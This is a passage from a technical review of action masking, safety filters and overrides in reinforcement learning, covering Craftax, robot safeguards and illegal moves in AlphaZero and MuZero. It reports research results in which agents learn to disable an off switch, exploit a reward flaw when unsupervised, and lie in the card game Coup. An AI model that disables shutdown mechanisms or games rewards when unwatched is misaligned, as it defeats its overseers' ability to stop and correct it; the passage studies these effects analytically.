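Without a mask, the probability of descending on a usable Craftax staircase fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, or roughly 12,000 gradient updates at the paper's batch sizes. In MiniHack, the probability of opening an adjacent closed door fell from 1/11 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities at roughly 0.5 to 1. Masking itself inflates these figures because 5 to 8 actions share the probability instead of 43, but that can explain a factor of about nine at most, and the gap in Craftax is a factor of thousands.

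The agents might instead have learned on the staircase itself that descending is a bad idea. In early Craftax experiments, when every achievement was worth one point, Matthews and colleagues found that agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out, so the designers made harder achievements worth more. But masked agents faced the same dangers and rewards as unmasked ones and kept descending, so danger alone is unlikely to explain the fall in probability.

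In deep reinforcement learning, changing a network's outputs at one state commonly changes them at others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that one gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states in a typical Atari run of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how repeatedly pushing some outputs down shifts probability towards whichever output is already most likely, which is similar to the effect in the corridor.

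Zabounidis and colleagues also cite, as a sign of suppression, that unmasked agents chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of steps early in training. This evidence is weaker because, with 5 to 8 valid actions out of 43, an agent choosing at random would choose a valid one in 12–19% of steps. The low rate shows that the agents had not yet learned to avoid invalid actions, not that they had unlearned the valid ones.

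In Craftax, the probability of descending stayed suppressed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, then recovered once agents reached staircases often enough for training to raise it there. Each run lasted a billion frames, so the agents had plenty of time to catch up. The table gives average returns in Craftax over four seeds for a feedforward network without memory, a recurrent network, and a hybrid of transformer and state-space layers. The maximum return is 226.

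| Training and test condition | Feedforward | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask in training or test | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask in training, true mask in test | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask in training, true mask withdrawn | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal-loss classifier, predicted mask in test | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-weighted classifier, true mask in test | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
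| Mask and KL-weighted classifier, predicted mask in test | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The hybrid network ended at 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, a difference of about 4%. In Craftax-Classic it did slightly better without the mask, at 19.2 against 18.9. In MiniHack, all the networks came close to the maximum under either method, but unmasked training took longer. The hybrid network needed 84% of its training frames to reach a return of 1 without the mask and 63% with it, while the recurrent network needed 29% without it and 16% with it. In these games, suppression therefore mainly delayed learning. A shorter training run could have ended before the networks recovered, which would have made masking look far more important.

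Even the remaining gap may not come entirely from suppression. The researchers wrote the Craftax mask by hand and counted an action as valid only if it was both possible and safe. The mask therefore blocks a few forbidden actions along with the invalid ones, such as walking into lava, which is possible but kills the player. This spares the masked agent some fatal mistakes that an unmasked agent has to learn from.

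The dip before the recovery is easy to misread from the logits. After 50 million frames, the unmasked network gave descending a probability below 0.0001 on a staircase, the same probability an agent might give after trying it there a thousand times with bad results. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how often training included that action in that kind of place. Comparing matched states also helps. An agent that has learned the rule about stairs should give descending a low probability in the corridor, but an equally low probability on the staircase suggests that the network has suppressed the action everywhere.

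### Features under a mask

The alignment condition depends on how similarly the network's last shared layer represents states where an action is valid and states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this similarity as the correlation between the layer's activations in the two kinds of state. The correlation stayed at about 0.8 to 1 throughout training in masked agents but dropped in unmasked agents, to around 0.3 for the descend action.

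The paper attributes the high correlation to the missing training signal under a mask, and concludes that a policy trained with a mask cannot identify the states where an action is valid once the mask is removed.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because a linear layer can still separate highly correlated features. In the corridor example, suppose the features are (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) on the staircase. Their dot product is 0.8, yet an action with weights (0, 10) gets a logit of 0 in the corridor and 6 on the staircase. The agents' input also lists the contents of every visible tile, including staircases. Freezing a masked network and training a small classifier on its features would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one.

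The paper treats the separation in unmasked agents as a by-product of suppression, not as real knowledge about validity. One of its own runs is evidence against this. In an unmasked agent trained with an added validity classifier, the correlation stayed near 0.75 while the probability of descending was low. The correlation then fell to about 0.3 as that probability recovered, between 125 and 150 million frames, so the features separated when the agent was learning to use staircases. The classifier may have caused some of the separation, so this run does not establish what happens in a plain unmasked agent.

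A comparison from a different field supports the idea that unmasked agents learn more about validity. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues trained agents to assign computing tasks from vehicles to roadside servers. An assignment is invalid if the server lacks capacity or if it keeps a vehicle on the same server when the vehicle has to move. One set of agents trained with a mask, and the other set, with the same network and settings, were penalised for invalid choices. The masked agents' reward stabilised after about 500,000 steps, while the penalised agents' reward stabilised at a lower level after about 900,000. The penalised agents' rate of invalid choices fell from a peak of about 65% to 3%.

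Sayegh and colleagues then used SHAP, which divides a network's output among its inputs, to see which inputs mattered. Inputs that determine validity, such as a server's free capacity, accounted for 0.597 of the total in penalised agents and 0.519 in masked ones. The difference is modest, and the reported spreads overlap slightly. The researchers also tested the agents with more servers than either set had trained with, splitting the same total capacity among them. The share of tasks placed dropped more steeply for the masked agents. This fits with weaker knowledge of the constraints, though masked and penalised agents also differ in other ways that could affect how they cope with change.

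### A classifier in place of the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose keeping the mask during training and teaching the network to predict it. They add a classifier, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, that uses the policy's features to estimate the probability that each action is valid. The hand-written rules provide its training labels. Training adds the classifier's loss, multiplied by 10, to PPO's loss, so the classifier also reshapes the shared features. When the true mask is unavailable, the system permits every action whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5.

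Most actions are invalid in most states, so easy cases would contribute much of an ordinary loss. The researchers first tried focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the correct answer. The multiplier is 0.01 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. But focal loss penalizes an error on an action the policy would never choose as heavily as an error on the action it is most likely to choose.

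Their second loss therefore adds a weight based on how much an error would change the policy:

$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability before masking, and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ are the probabilities after applying the true and predicted masks. Each term resembles one action's contribution to the KL divergence between the two masked policies, hence the name KL-balanced loss. The weights are rescaled to sum to one in each state. The masks subtract 20 from a blocked logit instead of removing the action, to keep the logarithms finite.

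Suppose the classifier mistakenly permits descending in a corridor, where the policy itself gives that action a probability of 0.4. The two logarithms differ by about 20, so the weight before rescaling is about 8. For an invalid action with a probability of 0.0001, the same mistake gets a weight of about 0.002. The method uses the hidden probability to predict which errors would matter if the true mask were removed.

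With the predicted mask, the hybrid network scored 43.2 in Craftax, about twice the 21.2 it reached with focal loss. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% drop from doing without the true mask, but they measure it against the 43.9 scored by the agent that trained without any mask. The hybrid network scored 48.8 with the true mask, so using the predicted mask instead lowered its score by about 11%. An appendix reports a drop of no more than 5% for classifiers trained with this weight on their loss, which does not match the main results.

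The agent trained without a mask is also the natural comparison, since it needs neither a mask nor a classifier when deployed. It scored slightly higher than the predicted-mask agent with the hybrid and recurrent networks and slightly lower with the feedforward network. The classifier speeds up learning early in training and provides an explicit list of permitted actions that people can inspect and correct. It also raised the hybrid network's score with the true mask from 45.6 to 48.8, but it did not improve the other two networks' scores in Craftax.

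The classifiers were 99% accurate, but accuracy can be misleading for actions that are rarely valid. If the agent can descend a staircase in only one state out of a thousand, a classifier that always predicts "invalid" for descending is right 99.9% of the time, yet its mask keeps the agent on the first floor. The agent's returns under the predicted mask are better evidence that the classifier recognises the rare states where an action is valid.

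All this requires correct validity labels during training. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study agents that must discover the mask by trying actions. They object to penalties because whether an action is valid is a fixed fact, and a penalty mixes it with a noisy reward. In their model, each attempt reveals an exact validity score that is a linear function of $d$ known features. An agent that avoids actions it can already predict to be invalid makes at most $d$ invalid attempts, because each one determines the score along a new direction in feature space. Real games don't provide exact scores, but the result supports learning validity separately from reward.

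### Why the collapse to −0.9 is hard to interpret

Agents trained with the mask but without a classifier scored −0.9 in Craftax when the true mask was removed, −0.8 or −0.9 in Craftax-Classic, and between 0.1 and 0.3 in MiniHack. Zabounidis and colleagues take this as proof that a masked policy learns nothing about when its actions are appropriate.

The scoring rules make the result look even worse. Craftax takes away 0.1 points for each health point lost and gives it back for each one recovered. The player has nine health points in Crafter, the game on which Craftax builds (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). A return of −0.9 therefore means that the agent achieved nothing and died, which is the same score it would get by standing still until something killed it. Hafner reports that a random agent averages 2.1 in Crafter, so the masked agents seem to have done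 worse than random.

A policy can do worse than random if it puts nearly all its probability on actions that have no effect. But the paper does not show that this happened, because it doesn't specify what these agents received in place of the true mask. Their scores appear in the column for predicted masks, but they had no trained classifier to predict one. According to an appendix, they collapse because they lack a classification head.

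The collapse is evidence about the policy if the software ran the policies on their raw probabilities. But if it used an untrained classifier, the classifier's arbitrary outputs determined which actions the agent could take, and a competent policy might have failed just as badly. In Craftax, the scores were also the same to one decimal place for all three networks, with almost no variation between seeds. A faulty substitute mask could produce such uniform scores, but so could a policy that always wastes its turn.

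The µRTS experiments are easier to interpret because Huang and Ontañón, and the team that repeated their work, turned the mask off. Their conflicting results show that an agent trained with a mask may fail without it. The Craftax result adds little to that until someone runs the same agents on their unmasked probabilities.

### High probability where there is no staircase

The appendix includes one measurement of the probabilities before masking. During the first 200 million frames, agents trained with the mask alone gave descending a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. The mask prevented them from ever descending in those states, so their behavior did not reveal this.

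This probability likely comes from spillover in the opposite direction from suppression. Descending was often a good choice on staircases, so training raised its weights. Corridors and staircases had highly correlated features, so the logit for descending rose in corridors too, and the mask removed the updates that would have lowered it. The probability is not left over from random initialisation, since it started at 1/43, and training never rewarded descending in a corridor.

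The probability on descending helps predict what the agent would do with the mask off. If it sampled from these probabilities, it would waste a third to a half of its steps trying to descend, before counting other invalid actions. But the probability is poor evidence that the agent prefers to descend in corridors or believes that descending works there, because no update had ever tested the action in that setting.

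Adding the classifier lowered the probability of actions in states where they were invalid, although the classifier's loss does not act directly on the policy's logits. By contrast, the extra loss that Lassoued and colleagues proposed for scheduling directly penalises probability on disallowed actions. A network with a separate classifier can correctly classify an action as invalid and still give it a high policy logit, so someone who looked only at the policy's logits would conclude that the network had not learned the rule.

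## Agents whose chosen actions are overridden

Unlike a mask, a supervisor or safety layer lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unacceptable. For example, a driving agent may choose to accelerate, and the safety system brakes instead. The training program must then attribute the outcome to either the chosen action or the executed one. The meaning of a disallowed action's probability after training depends largely on which one it uses.

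### A decision process with an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call this arrangement a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, has states, actions, rewards, a rule for how actions change the state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The modified version adds a function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

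An action mask is a special case in which $P_A$ rescales the permitted probabilities. Action replacement uses a different function. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues call sampling, the safeguard swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe one, so each permitted action gains an equal share of the disallowed mass $D(s)$:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{D(s)}{|A(s)|} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s)$$

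Policies P and Q from the earlier four-action table behaved identically under a mask. Under this kind of replacement, P executes its three permitted actions with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, while Q executes them with probabilities 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09. The probability on the disallowed action therefore affects what the agent does and what reward it earns, so training on that reward can change it.

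### What each algorithm converges to

Langlois and Everitt analyse three algorithms that keep a table of action values $q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, all three move the entry for the executed action towards a target. They differ only in the last term of that target:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:} \quad & r + \gamma \max_b q(s', b) \\
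\text{Virtual Sarsa:} \quad & r + \gamma\, q(s', b), \quad b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s') \\
\text{Empirical Sarsa:} \quad & r + \gamma\, q(s', a'), \quad a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The reward and the next state result from the executed action, so they are correct for that entry whether or not the agent chose the action. An override can affect the values only through the last term.

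Q-learning fills that term with the best action in the next state, even if the supervisor would replace it. Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, which by the end of training always picks the highest-valued action. Both therefore converge to the values the environment would have without overrides, and the resulting agent acts as if its chosen actions will always take effect.

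Empirical Sarsa updates its values using the action the system executes next, so they account for later overrides. But the agent still picks the action with the highest value, as though it could not be overridden. The agent therefore avoids situations where overrides will reduce its reward, but once in such a situation, it chooses the action that the supervisor will replace.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. In one counterexample, action 1 is worth 2 points, and action 3 is worth more unless the agent picks it with certainty. Doing so triggers the override, which lowers the value of action 3 to −0.8. As a result, no policy always picks the action that is best under that policy.

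Langlois and Everitt also consider methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favour those that get more reward. These methods don't assign value to individual actions, so every effect of the override on total reward influences the search. If the search succeeds, it finds the best policy for the system with the override in place. Under a plain mask, though, the search doesn't determine how much probability the policy puts on disallowed actions.

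On-policy methods, which learn from their current policy's behaviour, don't always adapt to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. This contradicts an earlier explanation for such differences, that on-policy methods adapt to overrides and off-policy methods don't.

The convergence proofs for the three table-based algorithms require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. An override that always replaces an action violates this condition. The action's table entry then keeps its starting value, so the agent's preference for the action depends on that value.

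### Three environments and a bandit

In the first test environment, the agent chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it lands in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting loses 3 points. When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, replaces the agent's real action with an abort.

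The other two environments are small grids in which the agent walks to a goal. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent partway unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the system replaces 90% of the agent's choices with random moves, most of them away from the goal.

| | First choice | Choice in simulation | Choice in reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
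|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In the first environment, all 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same choices, with more than 99% probability on the action shown. The average rewards follow from the environment's rules.

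Q-learning ends with nearly all its probability on exploiting the flaw in reality, although the supervisor turns that choice into an abort almost every time. Training did register the −3 penalty, but the update assigned it to the abort, the action the system executed. Because the agent explored at random in 10% of its training steps, about 7% of its simulated runs did not exploit the flaw, and the supervisor then let its real choice through. From those cases the agent learned, correctly, that exploiting the flaw earns 3 points when nobody intervenes. Here the high probability on the disallowed action is good evidence of what the agent learned about the action itself.

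In the grid results, the algorithms that ignore overrides leave the off switch alone but also drink the whisky, because both environments work by changing the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the better behaviour in both. If the training program recorded the agent's choice before the whisky changed it, the randomness would look like a property of the environment, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky.

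They tested a policy gradient method only in an appendix, on a bandit (a problem with a single decision) whose three actions earn 1, 0 and −1. The override favours actions the policy makes unlikely, executing each with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$. The three table-based algorithms put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 0.65 on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, split its probability almost evenly between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54. Equal probabilities on all three actions would have earned 0.

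Langlois and Everitt leave explaining REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. A likely cause of this behaviour is that REINFORCE's formula assumes the policy itself sampled the actions it learns from. PPO makes much the same assumption, which matters for the robot experiments below.

### A robot that always loses its first choice

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction once per episode and can take the stairs, take the ramp or wait. The ramp earns 2 points and waiting earns 0. On the stairs the robot would fall and lose 5 points, but whenever it chooses them, a supervisor sends it up the ramp instead. The robot estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards credited to that action, and chooses by a softmax over the estimates. The estimates start at 2 for the stairs and 0 for the other actions, so at first it chooses the stairs with probability 0.79.

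If training credits the chosen action, every choice of the stairs earns 2 points and the estimate for the stairs settles at 2. If training credits the executed action, those points go to the ramp, and the estimate for the stairs keeps its starting value of 2. Either way the robot ends with estimates of 2, 2 and 0, and with the same disallowed mass:

$$D = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.47$$

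Changing the supervisor shows how the two learners differ. The table gives the final estimate for the stairs, with the probability on disallowed actions in brackets.

| Supervisor's rule | Training credits the chosen action | Training credits the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Always replaces the stairs with the ramp | 2 (0.47) | 2 (0.47) |
| Always replaces the stairs with waiting | 0 (0.11) | 2 (0.47) |
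| Uses the ramp, but misses 1% of attempts | 1.93 (0.45) | −5 (0.0008) |

When training credits the action the robot chose, the probability it puts on disallowed actions reflects how well it does after the supervisor steps in. A probability of 0.47 on the stairs means that choosing them works as well as choosing the ramp, which is true while the supervisor is there. It doesn't show that the robot has learned anything about stairs. Even if the supervisor misses 1% of attempts, the resulting falls barely change the robot's average result.

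If the learning update credits the executed action and the supervisor blocks every attempt to take the stairs, the 0.47 reflects only the starting value. If that value had been −3, the disallowed mass would have been 0.006, and it would have looked as if the robot had learned to avoid the stairs. Once the supervisor misses a few attempts, the same learner experiences what happens on the stairs, and its disallowed mass becomes evidence about them.

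If the supervisor left after training under the first rule, both robots would still take the stairs and fall on 47% of their next visits.

### Which action the safeguard's designers credit

Researchers working on safe robots also have to choose whether to train on the action the agent chose or the one that was executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, the network that estimates action values, on the executed action, because it would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that never happened. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say that on-policy algorithms must store the chosen action, which treats the safeguard as part of the environment. A critic trained on chosen actions estimates what happens when the agent chooses an action, even if the safeguard replaces it, while a critic trained on executed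 actions estimates the effect of the action itself.

Krasowski and colleagues formalize the agent's environment with the safeguard included. Under action replacement, the reward for an unsafe choice is the average reward of its possible replacements, and this average is the same for every unsafe choice in a given state. A learner that credits this reward to the action it chose therefore gets no information about which unsafe actions are worse, so the relative probabilities it assigns to them are not evidence of what it knows about their dangers.

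Action projection keeps a little more information, because it executes the safe action closest to the one chosen. But if a robot's speed limit is 1, choices of 1.2 and 5 both become 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and finds that it removes information from the policy gradient. Aliasing does more damage when the projection is a differentiable layer inside the policy than when it is part of the environment. In the speed example, a small change to a choice of 5 leaves the executed speed at 1, so the gradient passing back through the layer is zero. Adding a penalty on unsafe choices trains the policy toward making fewer of them.

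Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, masking and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, using five algorithm variants with ten seeds each. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection. For both replacement and projection, crediting the chosen action and subtracting a penalty whenever the safeguard intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

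The intervention rate, the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action, estimates the average probability that an agent puts on disallowed actions if it samples its actions. On the pendulum, PPO with discrete actions and projection needed corrections in 28% of steps when training credited the executed action, though this varied widely. The rate was 3% when training credited the chosen action and zero when training added the penalty. TD3, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from actions its policy did not draw, needed no corrections even when training credited the executed action. A 28% intervention rate may therefore come from a mismatch between the algorithm and the choice of which action to credit, even on a task the algorithm can learn to do safely.

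### Robots tested without their safeguards

Krasowski and colleagues left the safeguard on when they tested their agents. Two later teams took it off.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used PPO to train agents to steer past obstacles to a goal. Their filter makes the smallest change to the agent's velocity that prevents a collision. They trained some agents with the filter, some with a penalty for choices the filter would correct, some with both and some with neither. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also used PPO, to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They filtered the drone's actions but credited the actions it had chosen, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The drone results are averages over five seeds.

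| Training | Safeguard on in test | Safeguard off in test |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, success rate: filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Drone, return out of 250: filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
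| Neither | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With the safeguard on, the filtered navigation agents perform almost identically, and so do the drone agents with penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. This performance doesn't show which agents will fail without the safeguard.

The navigation agent trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than the agent that never had one. The reward included a penalty for hitting obstacles, but the filter prevented collisions, so training did little to discourage the agent from steering at obstacles. The agent with neither safeguard collided during training and was penalized for it.

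Yang and colleagues credit the combination of filter and penalty with making the agent safe on its own. In this test, nearly all of the effect came from the penalty, which reached 91.9% alone and 92.7% with the filter. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in 1,000 test environments. The filter seems to help more when the agent's movements are noisy: the rates were 87.6% with the penalty alone and 91.7% with both. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which is valuable when training on a real robot.

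The drone's average return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when the filter was removed, which is consistent with the example of the robot at the junction. An agent that gets credit for its chosen actions can learn commands that work only because the filter corrects them. A penalty weight of 10 discouraged such commands enough that average return held up without the filter, though its spread across runs rose from 14 to 50.

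A high return doesn't mean that the drone had learned to respect the limits. The limits stopped 5% short of its assigned path, so following the path perfectly would have violated them. Every drone agent violated the limits once the filter was removed, though larger penalties made violations less common. Without the filter, the agents that had never trained with one earned the highest return.

Some papers accept reliance on a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a filter need not lower the best performance an agent can reach. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proposes that agents learn to "cooperate with the filter" and uses the same filter in training and deployment. These designs are sound if the filter stays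 in place, but they give no reason to expect the policy to put little probability on disallowed actions. They aim for the agent and filter to perform well together, and many choices by the agent can lead to the same filtered behaviour.

### Masking a reward instead of an action

Overrides often concern forbidden actions, and lying in a game is a clear example. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, studied it in Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. Their method leaves every action available and changes how much each kind of reward counts. The network estimates separate values for winning, successful lies, successful challenges and baiting opponents into false challenges. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

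$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_k m_k\, q_k(s,a)$$

The weights $m_k$ are the strategy mask. The researchers trained an agent with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else, then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 without further training, playing 5,000 games at each setting. With negative weights on lying, lies fell to nearly zero and the win rate barely changed. With a weight of 1 on lying, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often.

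A zero weight keeps the lying values from affecting the agent's choices, but training still updates them because the loss covers all four estimates. A logit hidden by an ordinary action mask gets no such training, so the lying values are much better evidence. They estimate how much lying reward the agent could expect after each action if it kept playing to win.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence of a suppressed tendency to lie, because setting the weight to 1 adds a reward for lying that played no part in the agent's choices during training. The figure shows what the agent does when successful lies are rewarded in their own right, whereas its tendency to lie in order to win is already visible at a weight of zero.

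## Illegal moves in board-game networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network gives each move a probability, called a prior, and estimates who is winning. A tree search then looks ahead from the current position, spends more visits on moves that have high priors or have turned out well, and picks a move based on the visit counts. The network is trained to match the distribution of these counts, whereas the agents in µRTS and Craftax learned from rewards for the actions they sampled. This difference in training affects how much probability the network gives to illegal moves.

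In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain that AlphaZero uses a simulator of the rules to mask illegal moves from the priors at every position in the search tree. Their own program, MuZero, has no simulator. It learns a network that predicts the consequences of each move and searches through the predicted positions. It can look up legal moves only for the real position at the root of the tree, so it masks only there. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider this safe because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. They don't report how much probability illegal moves keep.

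### How a target of zero lowers an illegal move

Let $t(a)$ be the share of the search's visits that went to move $a$. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy between these shares and the network's probabilities, and its gradient is simple:

$$L = -\sum_a t(a) \log \pi(a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i} = \pi(i) - t(i)$$

The search never visits an illegal move, so the loss gradient with respect to that move's logit is $\pi(i)$. Because this is always positive, each training step lowers the logit. If the software masks illegal moves before the softmax, their gradient is zero, as it was for the masked agents in µRTS.

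Because every visit goes to a legal move, and $\pi(a) = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{mask}}(a)$ for legal moves, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a t(a)\log \pi(a) = -\sum_a t(a) \log \pi_{\text{mask}}(a) \;-\; \log \alpha$$

The unmasked loss is the masked loss minus the logarithm of the permitted mass $\alpha$. Doherty and colleagues had to add this extra term, $-\log\alpha$, by hand for their optical networks. Under naive masking in µRTS, the term's gradient could change sign, but here its weight is always one, so every training position pushes probability towards the legal moves.

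The term is large at the start of training. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applied AlphaZero's method to chess, uses a list of roughly 1,860 possible moves, of which perhaps 20 are legal in a typical position. A network that gives every move on the list equal probability has an unmasked loss of about 7.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) and a masked loss of about 3.0. The difference of 4.5 nats corresponds to a permitted mass of about 1%.

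A target of zero doesn't distinguish an illegal move from a bad one. If the search never visits a legal move that gives away the queen, that move's target is also zero, and training lowers its probability too. Training would also lower the probability of a good legal move withheld from the targets. A low probability on illegal moves in general is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the rules. A harder test uses an illegal move that would be excellent if it were legal, such as a fork by a pinned knight, which can't move without exposing its own king. If the network gives the fork almost no probability, but a high one once the pin is removed, it has probably learned something about pins.

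### Invalid positions in MuZero's search

MuZero's search relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves low priors. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest total of average value so far and an exploration bonus proportional to the move's prior. Values range from 0 to 1, and at a position with 800 visits, an untried move's bonus is about 36 times its prior. A legal move with a prior of 0.05 therefore gets a bonus of 1.8 and is soon visited, while an illegal move with a prior of 0.0001 gets 0.004, which is rarely enough for a visit.

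*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) shows that MuZero's search sometimes includes illegal moves. The researchers trained MuZero on several games, including Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and added a decoder that turns the network's internal states back into pictures of the board. They display a Gomoku search tree with ten positions, five of which are invalid. In one, a player has put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The decoded pictures of invalid positions are blurry, and the researchers infer that such positions are unfamiliar to MuZero.

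The stone on an occupied point contradicts the strictest reading of MuZero's claim, but a small prior would be enough to produce it. Positions after the end of the game can't test the claim. No move is legal there, so the softmax puts all its probability on illegal moves whatever the network has learned. Guei and colleagues counted only these positions, whose share rose near the end of a game and in larger searches, when the program was running out of valid moves to explore. How often the search tried occupied points is unknown. The networks in their study were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained with 16 simulations per move instead of 800, so the original MuZero may have made fewer such errors.

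The invalid positions seem to have done little harm. White's late five in a row did not change the predicted result, and across 500 games the predictions stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Larger searches also made the Gomoku program stronger, even though they contained more invalid positions.

### Does training on illegal moves teach the board?

In *Learning to favor legal moves*, Hanan (2018) asked Leela's developers whether training made legal moves more probable or only ranked them better. Alexander Lyashuk replied that they trained illegal moves "as having zero probability". Lyashuk added that the network gave these moves so little probability that it would mostly avoid them even without a mask.

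Another participant, Harry M, thought this "very, very wasteful". Trevor G answered that it required no extra computation, since the ordinary loss does it automatically and a mask would need additional steps. But a third participant pointed out that the objection was about the network's capacity to learn, not its running time. A network that has to predict which of 1,860 moves are legal might have less capacity left to predict which are good.

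Timeroot (2018) made a similar complaint about alpha-zero-general, an open-source version of AlphaZero for several games, in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*. Timeroot argued that if a network is trained with targets of zero for invalid moves, its output reflects "How often is this move legal" as much as how good the move is.

As an extreme case, suppose a network receives no information about the board and can only learn one fixed score per move. Without masking, its best fit gives each move a probability equal to its average share of the search's visits over all positions. A move that is legal in 1% of positions, and gets 40% of the visits when it is, gets a probability of 0.004. A move that is always legal and always gets 4% of the visits gets 0.04. Where both are legal, the network gives the second move ten times the probability of the first, although the first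 gets ten times as many visits in the search. Zabounidis and colleagues found this suppression of rarely valid actions in Craftax, in a different kind of training.

A real network takes the board as input, so it can learn to raise the score of a rare move when the move becomes legal. The bias should shrink as training goes on, but how much remains would have to be measured. Timeroot reported that a copy of the program trained with a mask "appears to be learning several times faster", but gave no figures. If Timeroot judged by the training loss, the comparison was unfair, because a mask removes the $-\log\alpha$ term, which lowers the loss before the network has learned anything.

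Timeroot first proposed zeroing the illegal entries after the softmax, but soon corrected this. The change would have had no effect, because the loss already multiplies those entries by zero. Training pushes down the probability of illegal moves only through the sum that the softmax divides by, so the mask has to remove them from that sum. In 2021, another user reported slightly better results and about 5% faster training, but was comparing two ways of writing the mask and had no unmasked run. A proposed change to the code, *Network not punished for illegal moves*, is listed as open.

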